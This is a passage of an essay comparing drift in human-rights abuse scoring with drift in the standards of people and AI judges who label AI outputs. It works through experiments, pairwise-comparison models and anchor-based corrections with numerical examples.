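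Newer estimates haven't settled the question. *Estimating One-Sided-Killings From A Robust Measurement Model Of Human Rights*, the source of the current scores, allows for uncertainty in the death counts, but this alone doesn't correct for compilers who missed more killings in one decade than in another. The paper also doesn't test whether killing and torture fell together.

*A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) applies a more flexible model to CIRI's four scores and uses no records of mass killing. Its estimates have an average correlation of 97.4% with those of a standard dynamic model. This is reassuring about the statistical method but has little bearing on the dispute, because adding half a unit to every country's score in 2005 would alter the trend without changing the correlation between countries in that year.

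Fariss has the stronger argument about how the model works, but the critics are right that little of the evidence determines its trend. The data support a decline in mass killing by governments since the Cold War. Political imprisonment and disappearance probably declined too, since their scores improved without any correction. The evidence that torture declined is much weaker, because the uncorrected scores got worse and the direction of the correction comes mostly from data on other abuses.

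An anchor for torture would have to measure torture itself by one definition across several decades. Researchers could, for example, ask people detained in different years the same detailed questions about what the police did to them, without using the word "torture". They would still have to allow for fading memories and the victims who had died, both of which would make the earlier decades look milder than they were.

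## Do the standards of people who label AI outputs drift?

AI developers can test for drift more directly than human rights researchers can, because they can have the same text judged again. A developer can store an answer from 2023 and have people relabel it in 2026. If the label changes, the answer can't be the reason. Human rights researchers can't go back and observe what happened in a Guatemalan police station in 1985. They also rely on monitors such as the State Department, whose later reports can describe the same conduct in harsher words, while people who label AI outputs read the answer itself.

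Drift can still enter in five places. One is the AI judge, a model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater.

| Where drift can enter | Counterpart in human rights scoring | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of answers | How common abuse is in the world | Harmful answers become rare, and borderline ones start to look bad |
| The written guidelines | The PTS codebook | A developer adds a rule about medical advice |
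| The rater pool | Turnover among student coders | A new contractor hires stricter people |
| The individual rater | A coder who scores reports for decades | A rater comes to expect more of a good answer |
| The AI judge | None | A developer switches to a newer version |

The evidence is strongest for AI judges, which several teams tested on fixed sets of texts in 2026, and weakest for individual raters.

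### The mix of answers

A rater's standard can shift because the cases she sees have changed. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 84 Harvard students who played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. Several hundred Americans had rated the proposals beforehand, so the researchers knew which ones most people found ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

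For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%, or roughly three unethical proposals among the last 72. Levari and colleagues compared the first 48 decisions with the last 48. Students who saw a constant mix treated ambiguous proposals the same way in both sets, while students who saw fewer unethical proposals over time rejected more of the ambiguous ones in the last set. The interaction measuring this difference was about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

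Most of the other experiments in the series used dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent. Levari and colleagues didn't try warnings or payment with the ethics proposals, so it is unclear whether a careful rater could resist the effect when judging proposals.

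The same thing could happen to people who label AI answers, because developers train models to give fewer harmful ones. Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and 300 are borderline, and that raters flag all of the first group and half of the second, or 35% of all answers. A newer model gives only 40 clearly harmful answers and the same number of borderline ones. Raters would flag 19% of its answers by the old standard, but 25% if they now object to 70% of the borderline ones. The developer would then see the flagged share fall by 10 percentage points instead of 16. Fariss suggests a similar process for monitors.

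The effect is less well established for judgements like these than for dots. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with 138 students, who decided whether statements about a person's behaviour described a mental illness. As clear symptoms became rarer, the students counted more of the statements as illness. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect it only 65% of the time.

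Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, couldn't reproduce a related result about which bodies young women judge to be overweight. The judgements of its 201 participants shifted in the expected direction, but much less than those of the original 419, and the shift was not significant. The replicators blame the design, which included very few pictures that people are unsure how to judge. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page for proposing replications, lists the 2018 experiments and includes a call for collaborators to repeat them.

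Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier experiments. When the same people learned after every answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and compensate, while feedback makes people notice their false alarms and become cautious.

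Many AI answers have no agreed correct label, so raters often can't get such feedback, and the expansion seems the more likely risk. But a developer that tests raters on answers with known labels and tells them about each mistake might push them the other way, making them miss more of the rare harmful answers.

Raters also work out what they want by reading answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers kept revising their criteria while they graded a model's outputs, and called this criteria drift. Teachers do something similar when they change a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes are common. A new model makes new mistakes, so raters' criteria can change without anyone intending it.

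*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are only reacting to the particular outputs they saw. For example, a labeler who is tired of one model's long introductions may start marking summaries down for them, then forget this criterion when the next model writes short ones. By contrast, if she decides after fifty summaries that a good one must name its sources, she has a new standard and would now mark the first few differently.

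### The written guidelines

Changes to the guidelines should be the easiest drift to find, if the developer keeps dated versions. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and transparency, and that it retired much of the detailed style guidance. It reasons that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

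The Model Spec isn't a handbook for raters, and OpenAI could rearrange its principles without changing any labels. But if a developer made the same change to its raters' instructions, the raters would lose a rule for choosing between two answers that differ only in formatting, and would have to go by taste. The labels would then depend more on who the raters were.

Many edits to written rules don't change what the rules require. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) copied the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. Many of the edits changed only punctuation or capital letters, but in a few cases moderators added rules that would affect which posts they removed.

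Incentives can affect ratings as much as rules do. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers rate notes that add context to posts. In October 2022 the platform introduced Rating Impact, a score that rewards volunteers when their ratings match a note's eventual status. The share of notes that reached "helpful" status then rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Volunteers in the minority also turned away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.

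These figures don't measure drift, because they cover different notes before and after the change, and the platform's algorithm helps decide each note's status. But they suggest that if a developer starts paying raters for agreement, this could change which cases the raters take on and perhaps how they judge them.

### The rater pool

Labels can also drift because the raters change, even if each rater's standard stays the same. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a message was stigmatising for 62% of items. In the next round, with one newcomer and two returning annotators, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, and the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

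If the two returning annotators had split the items between them, they would have flagged about 27%. If the newcomer had labeled a third of the items, the figure would have been about 40%, and a reader of the totals might have concluded that stigma had become much more common. The increase would actually have come from disagreement among the three annotators, which causes drift only when the mix of people changes.

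Quality control can also shift labels by changing whose ratings are counted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave similar requests similar ratings scored them about 13 points higher than people who did not. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. A developer that tightened its quality checks halfway through a project could therefore get harsher labels even if no rater had changed their mind. It couldn't easily avoid this through recruitment, because age, politics and similar traits did almost nothing to predict who would be inconsistent.

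### The individual rater

According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), the standard way to check an individual rater is to give her the same items again later, though this is slow and expensive.

However, changed labels don't prove that a rater's standards drifted. Suppose a rater labels 100 borderline answers in January, flags 40 as harmful, and labels all 100 again in December.

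| What happened | Changed to harmful | Changed to acceptable | Flagged in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| A stricter standard | 25 | 5 | 60 |

She changed 30 labels in both cases, so the share of changed labels is the same, but the direction of the changes distinguishes the two cases, as it did when the PTS coders rescored old reports. If she were merely inconsistent, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur only about three times in 10,000.

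People often change their answers within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

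Some of this looks like gradual change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Many participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which may be because they were getting tired or because they had settled on what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and keep those that reflect settled priorities, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't reveal a person's reasons.

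*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a three-wave survey in which most changes of judgement between the first and second waves did not last until the third. People who had changed once were more likely to change again. They were wavering, and over many raters such changes would mostly cancel out.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at people who had scored the same AI answer more than once. One person gave the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions, changes that seem unlikely to reflect a new standard. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. They chose these cases for their large differences, so the sample can't show how often raters' scores change.

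Raters can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers for form and meaning and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. On a five-point scale, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But they were apparently judging how similar the answers were, which doesn't require a view of what is acceptable.

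The most suggestive evidence over a longer period comes from Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, in which an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, shifted by one step, so the change was systematic. Because the study had one reader and such an unusual task, it shows only that a careful person's labels can shift in a pattern.

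Other studies use the word "drift" for fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which people named the objects in small photographs. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 annotators lost more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of a session. The photographs have correct labels, so these annotators were making more mistakes rather than applying a new standard. AI answers have no correct label, so a tired rater and a stricter one can look the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for changes in the rater's state, because a distortion that many raters share may pass into the reward model.

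A longer gap between labels can also coincide with lower agreement without causing it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.98. For labels more than a day apart, kappa was 33 points lower. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, and the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time, so they don't show that anyone's standard changed.

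Raters may also label differently simply because they have learned the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labeled the same texts before and after the main job, which is the right design for detecting such a change.

We found no study in which people labeled the same AI answers again after a year or more. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed for such a test, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. So we don't know whether raters in 2026 hold AI answers to a higher standard than raters did in 2022. The PTS coders were, if anything, slightly more lenient after ten years, so we shouldn't assume that standards always become stricter.

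### The AI judge

Researchers can give an AI judge the same text repeatedly without waiting years between attempts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI models grade 2,377 student essays and compared older versions with newer ones in five cases. In all five, the severity of the marks changed by more than chance could explain. The largest shift was 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a school that switched versions between two years could have seen marks fall steeply even if the essays were equally good.

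The usual check, correlation with human marks, would have missed much of this because it doesn't measure how harsh a judge is overall. For the Portuguese essays, every judge's correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. One provider also withdrew a model during the study. A developer whose judge is withdrawn can't use it to score new answers.

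Newer LLM judges aren't reliably stricter than older ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three freely available models score the same research proposals. The table shows how far the average score moved between versions, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% of proposals changed.

| Change of version | Shift in average | Top 30% that changed |
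|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Mistral's average doesn't show that the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one and could list more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, but it no longer turned those assessments into different scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same version worked normally on computer code.

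Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. A judge can raise or lower every score by a similar amount, which resembles the shared movement of cut points in Fariss's model. It can weight the criteria differently, so that one proposal overtakes another. Or it can stop distinguishing good proposals from bad ones, as Mistral did. An average can't show which of these occurred. With Gemma, over a third of the top group changed while the average barely moved, though some of that turnover is probably noise, since even the same version doesn't always give a proposal the same score.

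A new judge might score differently because it has more information about the subject, which would be an information effect. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal, a test that human rights researchers cannot run. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from zero, and they could rule out an effect as large as 0.143. Differences in information about the proposals therefore explain little of the gap.

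In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reach a compatible result with judges that compare two answers. Among the upgrades they tried, only moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up robustly improved accuracy.

A developer can change an AI judge by changing its instructions, without replacing the model. For *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers kept the same model but gave it stricter instructions, including one to choose the lower of two scores in borderline cases. PTS coders have the opposite rule for doubtful cases. The researchers did this to test a method for telling whether the judge or the system it judges has changed.

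An AI judge that scores each answer separately, with no record of earlier ones, can't react to a changing mix as Levari's students did. Retraining it on recent answers could still change its standard. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on examples in which one category became rare, and it erred in the opposite direction from people. It recognised only 61% of the cases in that category when tested on a mix with few of them. Their network was tiny compared with a language model, so this is weak evidence of how a large judge would behave.

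Classifiers that filter or measure harmful text have the same problem as AI judges, and researchers noticed it earlier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how toxic a text is. Its owners retrain it often, but researchers had been comparing new models with toxicity scores copied from older papers. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every model in HELM, a benchmark for language models, with a recent version of the API, and the models' ranking changed. When a ranking depends on the share of texts that score above a cutoff, even shifting every score by the same amount can change it, because one model may have many texts just below the cutoff and another almost none.

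## Which kinds of drift survive in pairwise comparisons?

A preference label records only which of two answers the rater thinks is better, so it involves no cutoff. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that she picks A over B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, so it depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1, she picks A 62% of the time. If she then becomes stricter and takes a point off every answer, the scores fall to 0.5 and 0, but the difference is still 0.5, so she still picks A 62% of the time.

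Strictness can change by a different amount for each prompt without affecting the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a model on preference labels without a separate reward model, proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no preference between them. Raters could therefore become much stricter about medical questions and only slightly stricter about poems without changing their labels. The paper also proves that the original and shifted scores lead to the same trained model.

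A moving cut point, which Fariss's model corrects, therefore affects absolute ratings, labels for whether a model should have refused, and votes that both answers are bad, but not plain pairwise comparisons. Comparisons of countries within a single year are similarly protected.

### Stricter voters, same ranking

Both effects appear in the same votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

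For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. From January to August 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, it rose by about 14 points. Over those months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change (95% interval −1.9 to 1.9 points). That share had fallen during 2023, but few people were voting then, and only on a small set of early models.

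This is the best evidence so far that people who judge AI become stricter. The rise was just as steep within individual voters, so turnover can't be the whole explanation, although Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address. Visitors wrote new prompts each time instead of relabeling old answers, so harder prompts could have produced some of the rise, but adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length reduced it only to 1.57 points a month.

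A "both are bad" button can still distort a ranking, because it changes which comparisons produce a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of the votes on 50 easy prompts and 80% on 50 hard ones, or 70% overall. If voters then become stricter and reject both answers to half of the hard prompts, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes falls to 67%, even though no voter has changed their mind about which answer is better.

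A tie option adds a cut point too. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a version of the model in which a rater picks an answer only if its lead exceeds a margin. If A is ahead by 1 and the margin is 0.5, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18%, and the rest are ties. If the margin grows to 1, A wins 50% and B 12%. A developer who discards the ties would see A's share rise from 77% to 81% and might think A had improved.

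But ties can become more common even if the margin stays the same. When Meta collected labels for its Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches, raters marked more and more pairs as nearly equal. *Llama 2* (2023) attributes this to the answers becoming so good that it was hard to choose between them.

### When raters weigh qualities differently

Stricter rating cancels out in a pairwise comparison only if it lowers both answers' scores equally. It doesn't cancel out if raters start to care more about one quality and the two answers differ in that quality. For example, suppose an answer's score is its helpfulness minus a weight times its harm. Answer A has helpfulness 2 and harm 1, while B has helpfulness 1 and harm 0. Raters will then prefer A if the weight is below 1 and B if it rises above 1.

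| Rater's standard | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weight 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Harm weight 0.5, one point off every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Harm weight 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |

A's score falls from 1.5 to 0.5 whether raters become stricter about everything or only about harm. Comparing A with B distinguishes the two changes, which absolute ratings of A alone can't do.

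If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from raters with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, A wins 50% of the time and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally, even though each group preferred one of them. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the 50% estimate more precise. With four old labels for every new one, the estimate of A's win rate would be 57%, so the result depends on the proportion of labels collected in each period.

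Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The date of a comparison is one of their examples. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the others.

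Suppose 60% of the labels comparing answers A and B come from earlier raters who thought A was one point better, and 40% come from later raters who thought A was ten points worse. If raters always pick the answer they think is better, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though averaging the raters' own scores would put A 3.4 points behind. A mild preference among earlier raters can therefore outweigh a much stronger objection among later ones.

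Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had. A developer could look for a similar spread in labels from different years, but would still have to work out whether the spread came from the difference in years or from ordinary disagreement between raters.

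Comparisons with a refusal are especially sensitive to a change in the harm weight. A refusal does no harm and gives no help, so in this example it scores 0 under either weight and works like a fixed cut point. An answer with helpfulness 1 and harm 1 scores 0.5 under the old weight and −0.5 under the new one, so the share of comparisons it wins against the refusal falls from 62% to 38%.

### Do raters' weights change?

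The Arena result doesn't rule out a change in weights. If voters came to prefer shorter answers, concise models would gain votes. But a concise model is sometimes the stronger of a pair and sometimes the weaker, so the gains and losses could cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share can hide such changes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes don't fit the assumption that each model has a single score, and suggests that differences in what voters value may be one reason.

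The kidney study gives more direct evidence, because its participants chose between two patients each time. Keswani and colleagues identified 153 of 404 participants whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. The weight they gave to facts such as a patient's number of dependent children or years on the waiting list changed markedly between sessions. Models trained on these participants' own choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest group. In three of four tests, errors also increased with the number of choices made since training. Some of this is probably noise, because careless choices also make a person's weights appear to change.

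Developers see similar failures in practice without knowing the cause. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers repeatedly collected new preference labels. Their reward models correctly predicted only about 55 to 60% of later labels on one kind of chat and 50 to 55% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers had kept the raters' guidelines almost constant, and they attribute the second result to the changing nature of interactive conversations. Results from the classifiers trained on old human rights reports were ambiguous in the same way, since new material and a new standard both reduce accuracy.

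### Old and new answers without a common zero

Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether answers improved between 2023 and 2026 if raters compare answers only within the same year. Adding 5 to the score of every 2026 answer would leave each predicted choice unchanged. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes this as a general failure of the Bradley–Terry model, which has no unique best-fitting scores when groups of items are never compared with each other.

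A few comparisons between the groups would be enough to estimate the gap. If a 2026 answer beats a 2023 answer 73% of the time, it is about one point ahead, and every other answer's score can be worked out from that. But the older answers have to win occasionally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites a 1957 result that if one group wins every comparison with the other, the estimated gap has no finite value. Such a sweep could easily happen with AI answers written three years apart.

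The links also have to reflect a constant standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models competing on two kinds of task, with the mix gradually shifting from one to the other. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. When the weaker model was retired halfway through, its old results still counted, and the final ranking differed completely from the one in which all four kept competing. A change in what raters value could alter a ranking in the same way, because old comparisons would still reflect the earlier standard.

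Most preference data are also disconnected, though less obviously, because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. The labels therefore don't show whether a good answer about tax is better than a good poem. This matters if a developer reads the average reward score as a measure of progress or discards every answer below a fixed score. It doesn't matter for training, where the model only has to choose among answers to one prompt.

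A reward model will still score all these answers on one scale, because it applies what it learned from some texts to others. If raters preferred accurate answers in 2023, the model will also reward accuracy in 2026 answers. But if every 2026 answer cites sources and no 2023 answer does, no comparison tests whether raters value citations. The model's score for citations then depends on how it generalises and has no support in the labels.

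### Training on preferences that change

Statisticians have long adapted the Bradley–Terry model to sports teams whose strength changes. A dynamic version gives each score a date:

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r_A(t) − r_B(t))

A single date rarely has enough comparisons to estimate its scores separately, so *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) also uses results from nearby dates, giving closer dates more weight. This helps connect teams that didn't meet in a given week. It can't show whether all the teams improved together, because adding the same amount to every score on one date still changes no prediction.

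Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought the dynamic model to AI training. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), trains a model on its raters' latest preferences by giving older labels less weight:

weight of a label = γ^age

A label's age is the number of time steps between it and the newest label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label 50 steps old counts for about 8% of a new one. In the example with answers A and B, if each old label counted for a tenth of a new one, the model would learn that A wins 40% of the time, close to the 38% of the time that later raters would choose A.

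Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a version of Llama 2, using preference labels with simulated drift. In one test, the labels first followed a reward model for helpfulness and then one for safety. In another, the labels moved gradually from American survey answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the newest preferences more than 60% of the time in the survey test, against about 55% for ordinary training. Its lead reached about 20 points when preferences changed sharply and only a few labels reflected the new ones. Adding the date to each prompt and training as usual barely helped.

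The method did no worse than ordinary training when there was no drift, but it gave little benefit when drift was moderate. In a test that switched between two general reward models, the two methods performed about equally well when the old and new labels disagreed on at most 70% of the pairs. A 70% disagreement rate is very large; in the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer only 6 to 20% of the time.

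Discounting also reduces the weight of old labels that are still valid. If a developer collected most of its labels about dangerous chemistry in 2023, NS-DPO would gradually reduce their weight to almost nothing, even if raters still agreed with every one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how to keep training language models, warns that a newly preferred answer may violate older safety assumptions. Keswani and colleagues add that giving recent choices more weight makes sense if people have changed their minds, but that random inconsistency requires methods that tolerate noise.

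Later methods try to adapt faster or forget more selectively. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers current preferences from a few recent examples, without retraining. *PREFER* (2026) updates its estimates of a simulated user's preferences after each piece of feedback on its summaries of product reviews. When the user began to care about a different aspect of the product, the estimates changed too, but with a delay.

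*PEARL* (2026) aims to forget only the preferences that have changed. In one simulation, 75% of users changed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. Every method did much worse during the change, and *PEARL* ended up beating a simple method that always chose what currently looked best by 3.6 points. *PEARL* excludes endless drift as unrealistic. But on Chatbot Arena, the standard for an acceptable answer was still rising after 16 months, although nobody has shown that the weights behind voters' choices kept changing too.

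## How could preference labels be corrected for a changing standard?

A developer can measure how much the standard has changed by having raters relabel the same set of answers in each period. If raters flag those answers more often in 2026 than in 2023, the developer can use the difference to adjust the labels on everything else. NS-DPO gives old labels less weight, which doesn't show how much the standard has changed.

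These fixed answers serve as anchors, as Fariss's records of mass killing do, but they don't require anyone's standard to have stayed constant, because their text doesn't change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Audits need planning, because a developer that didn't keep the right records in 2023 can't recreate them in 2026.

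### Collecting labels that can be compared

The developer first records who gave each label, when, and under which version of the guidelines. For labels from an AI judge, the developer records the model version and the prompt. The developer should also record the order in which a rater saw the answers, because a mediocre answer may look better after a terrible one. The model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) needs this order because it lets a rating depend on the case the rater judged just before.

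Next, the developer chooses the anchors. Borderline answers are the most sensitive to a change in the standard. A change that leads raters to flag a borderline answer 61% of the time instead of 50% would raise the rate for an answer they already flagged 99% of the time to only 99.4%.

V-Dem has a similar problem with its expert ratings of countries, because one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". It therefore asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries. In *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain that they wrote each vignette to fall near the boundary between two levels, and spread the vignettes over the whole scale. After each round, they look for vignettes that experts rank inconsistently and write new ones. A developer could do the same by choosing, for every major topic, answers close to each boundary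 in its guidelines.

The anchors should also include severe cases. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine AI models with people who had rated hate speech on ten questions. The models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people (a correlation of 0.92), but they applied a much higher threshold than people did on the gravest questions, such as whether a comment called for violence or genocide. Anchors that included only mild insults would not have revealed this difference.

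Raters then label the anchors in every period without knowing which answers are anchors or how old they are. The anchors should look the same each time. The old reports that the PTS coders rescored did not, because they had dates only the first time.

Mixing the anchors into ordinary work also exposes them to the same influences as the live answers. Levari's experiments suggest that if raters received the anchors in a separate batch full of harmful answers, they might judge the anchors more leniently than similar answers in their daily work. The developer would then underestimate the drift.

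### Keeping some of the same raters

A change of reviewers can badly distort a trend. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Reviewers scored recordings of its interviews in batches from March to August 2026. Reviewer A worked on every batch, while reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. B was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, so B's arrival lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, which flattened the raw trend. After adjusting for strictness, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

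They could make this adjustment because A and B scored the same batches, which showed how much stricter B was, and because A had also scored the batches before May. But the adjustment works only if A's standard stayed constant. If both reviewers had become more lenient at the same rate, the scores would look the same as if the agent had improved. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. They could have tested the reviewers' standards directly by having A rescore some of the March recordings in August, and B some of those from May.

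V-Dem also uses bridge coders, experts who rate at least one additional country over a long period. According to V-Dem, about 600 of its experts, or 12%, do this. Their scores help V-Dem tell whether the experts on one country are stricter than the experts on another. A developer that uses several contractors could similarly have some raters label answers from more than one contractor's set.

Other V-Dem experts link periods by coding both the nineteenth century and about twenty years of the twentieth, usually 1900 to 1920. Many of them give these shared years higher scores than the modern experts do. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because the historical experts are used to a time when most countries scored lower. If a historical expert's scores for a country average 2.6 over the shared years and the modern experts' scores average 2.0, V-Dem lowers its starting estimates for the country's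 earlier years by 0.6. The model then combines these estimates with the expert's actual scores and the vignettes.

V-Dem now reduces such differences in advance by asking new experts to code 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years. These experts' scores have been closer to those of experts who coded the whole period. New raters of AI answers could likewise label a range of old answers before current ones.

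If the developer changes its guidelines, the same raters should label the anchors under the old rules just before the change and under the new rules soon after. Any difference then probably comes from the change in rules, since the raters and the answers are the same. Asking raters to apply the old rules again months later would be less reliable because they may have forgotten how they used them.

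### A rise that may be a fall

Suppose raters flag 30% of a model's live answers as harmful in one period and 36% in the next. Over the same two periods, the share of anchors they flag rises from 30% to 40%, even though the anchors haven't changed. The increase in flagged live answers therefore doesn't show that the model has become more harmful.

To correct for the change in the standard, the developer converts the percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of flagged to unflagged answers. Moving the cut point adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

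| | First period | Second period, as labelled | Second period, on the first period's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors flagged | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Log-odds for anchors | −0.85 | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| Live answers flagged | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| Log-odds for live answers | −0.85 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

Subtracting the anchors' shift of 0.44 from the live answers' −0.58 gives −1.02, or about 27%. By the first period's standard, the share of harmful live answers fell by three percentage points instead of rising by six.

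Subtracting ten percentage points would give almost the same result here, 26%, but it would turn a rate of 5% into −5%, whereas subtracting 0.44 in log-odds turns it into 3.3%.

The fall isn't certain, though. With 400 independent anchor labels in each period, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.15 to 0.73, so the corrected live rate could be anywhere from 21% to 33%, which includes the original 30%. The developer would need about 1,200 anchor labels per period to rule out 30%, and more once the uncertainty in the live rates is included. Ten raters who label the same 40 answers don't provide 400 independent labels, because an unusual answer affects ten labels at once.

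Labelling the same answers twice removes much of the chance variation between answers. If 60 of 400 anchors changed from acceptable to harmful and 20 changed the other way, the interval for the corrected rate would narrow to about 23–30%.

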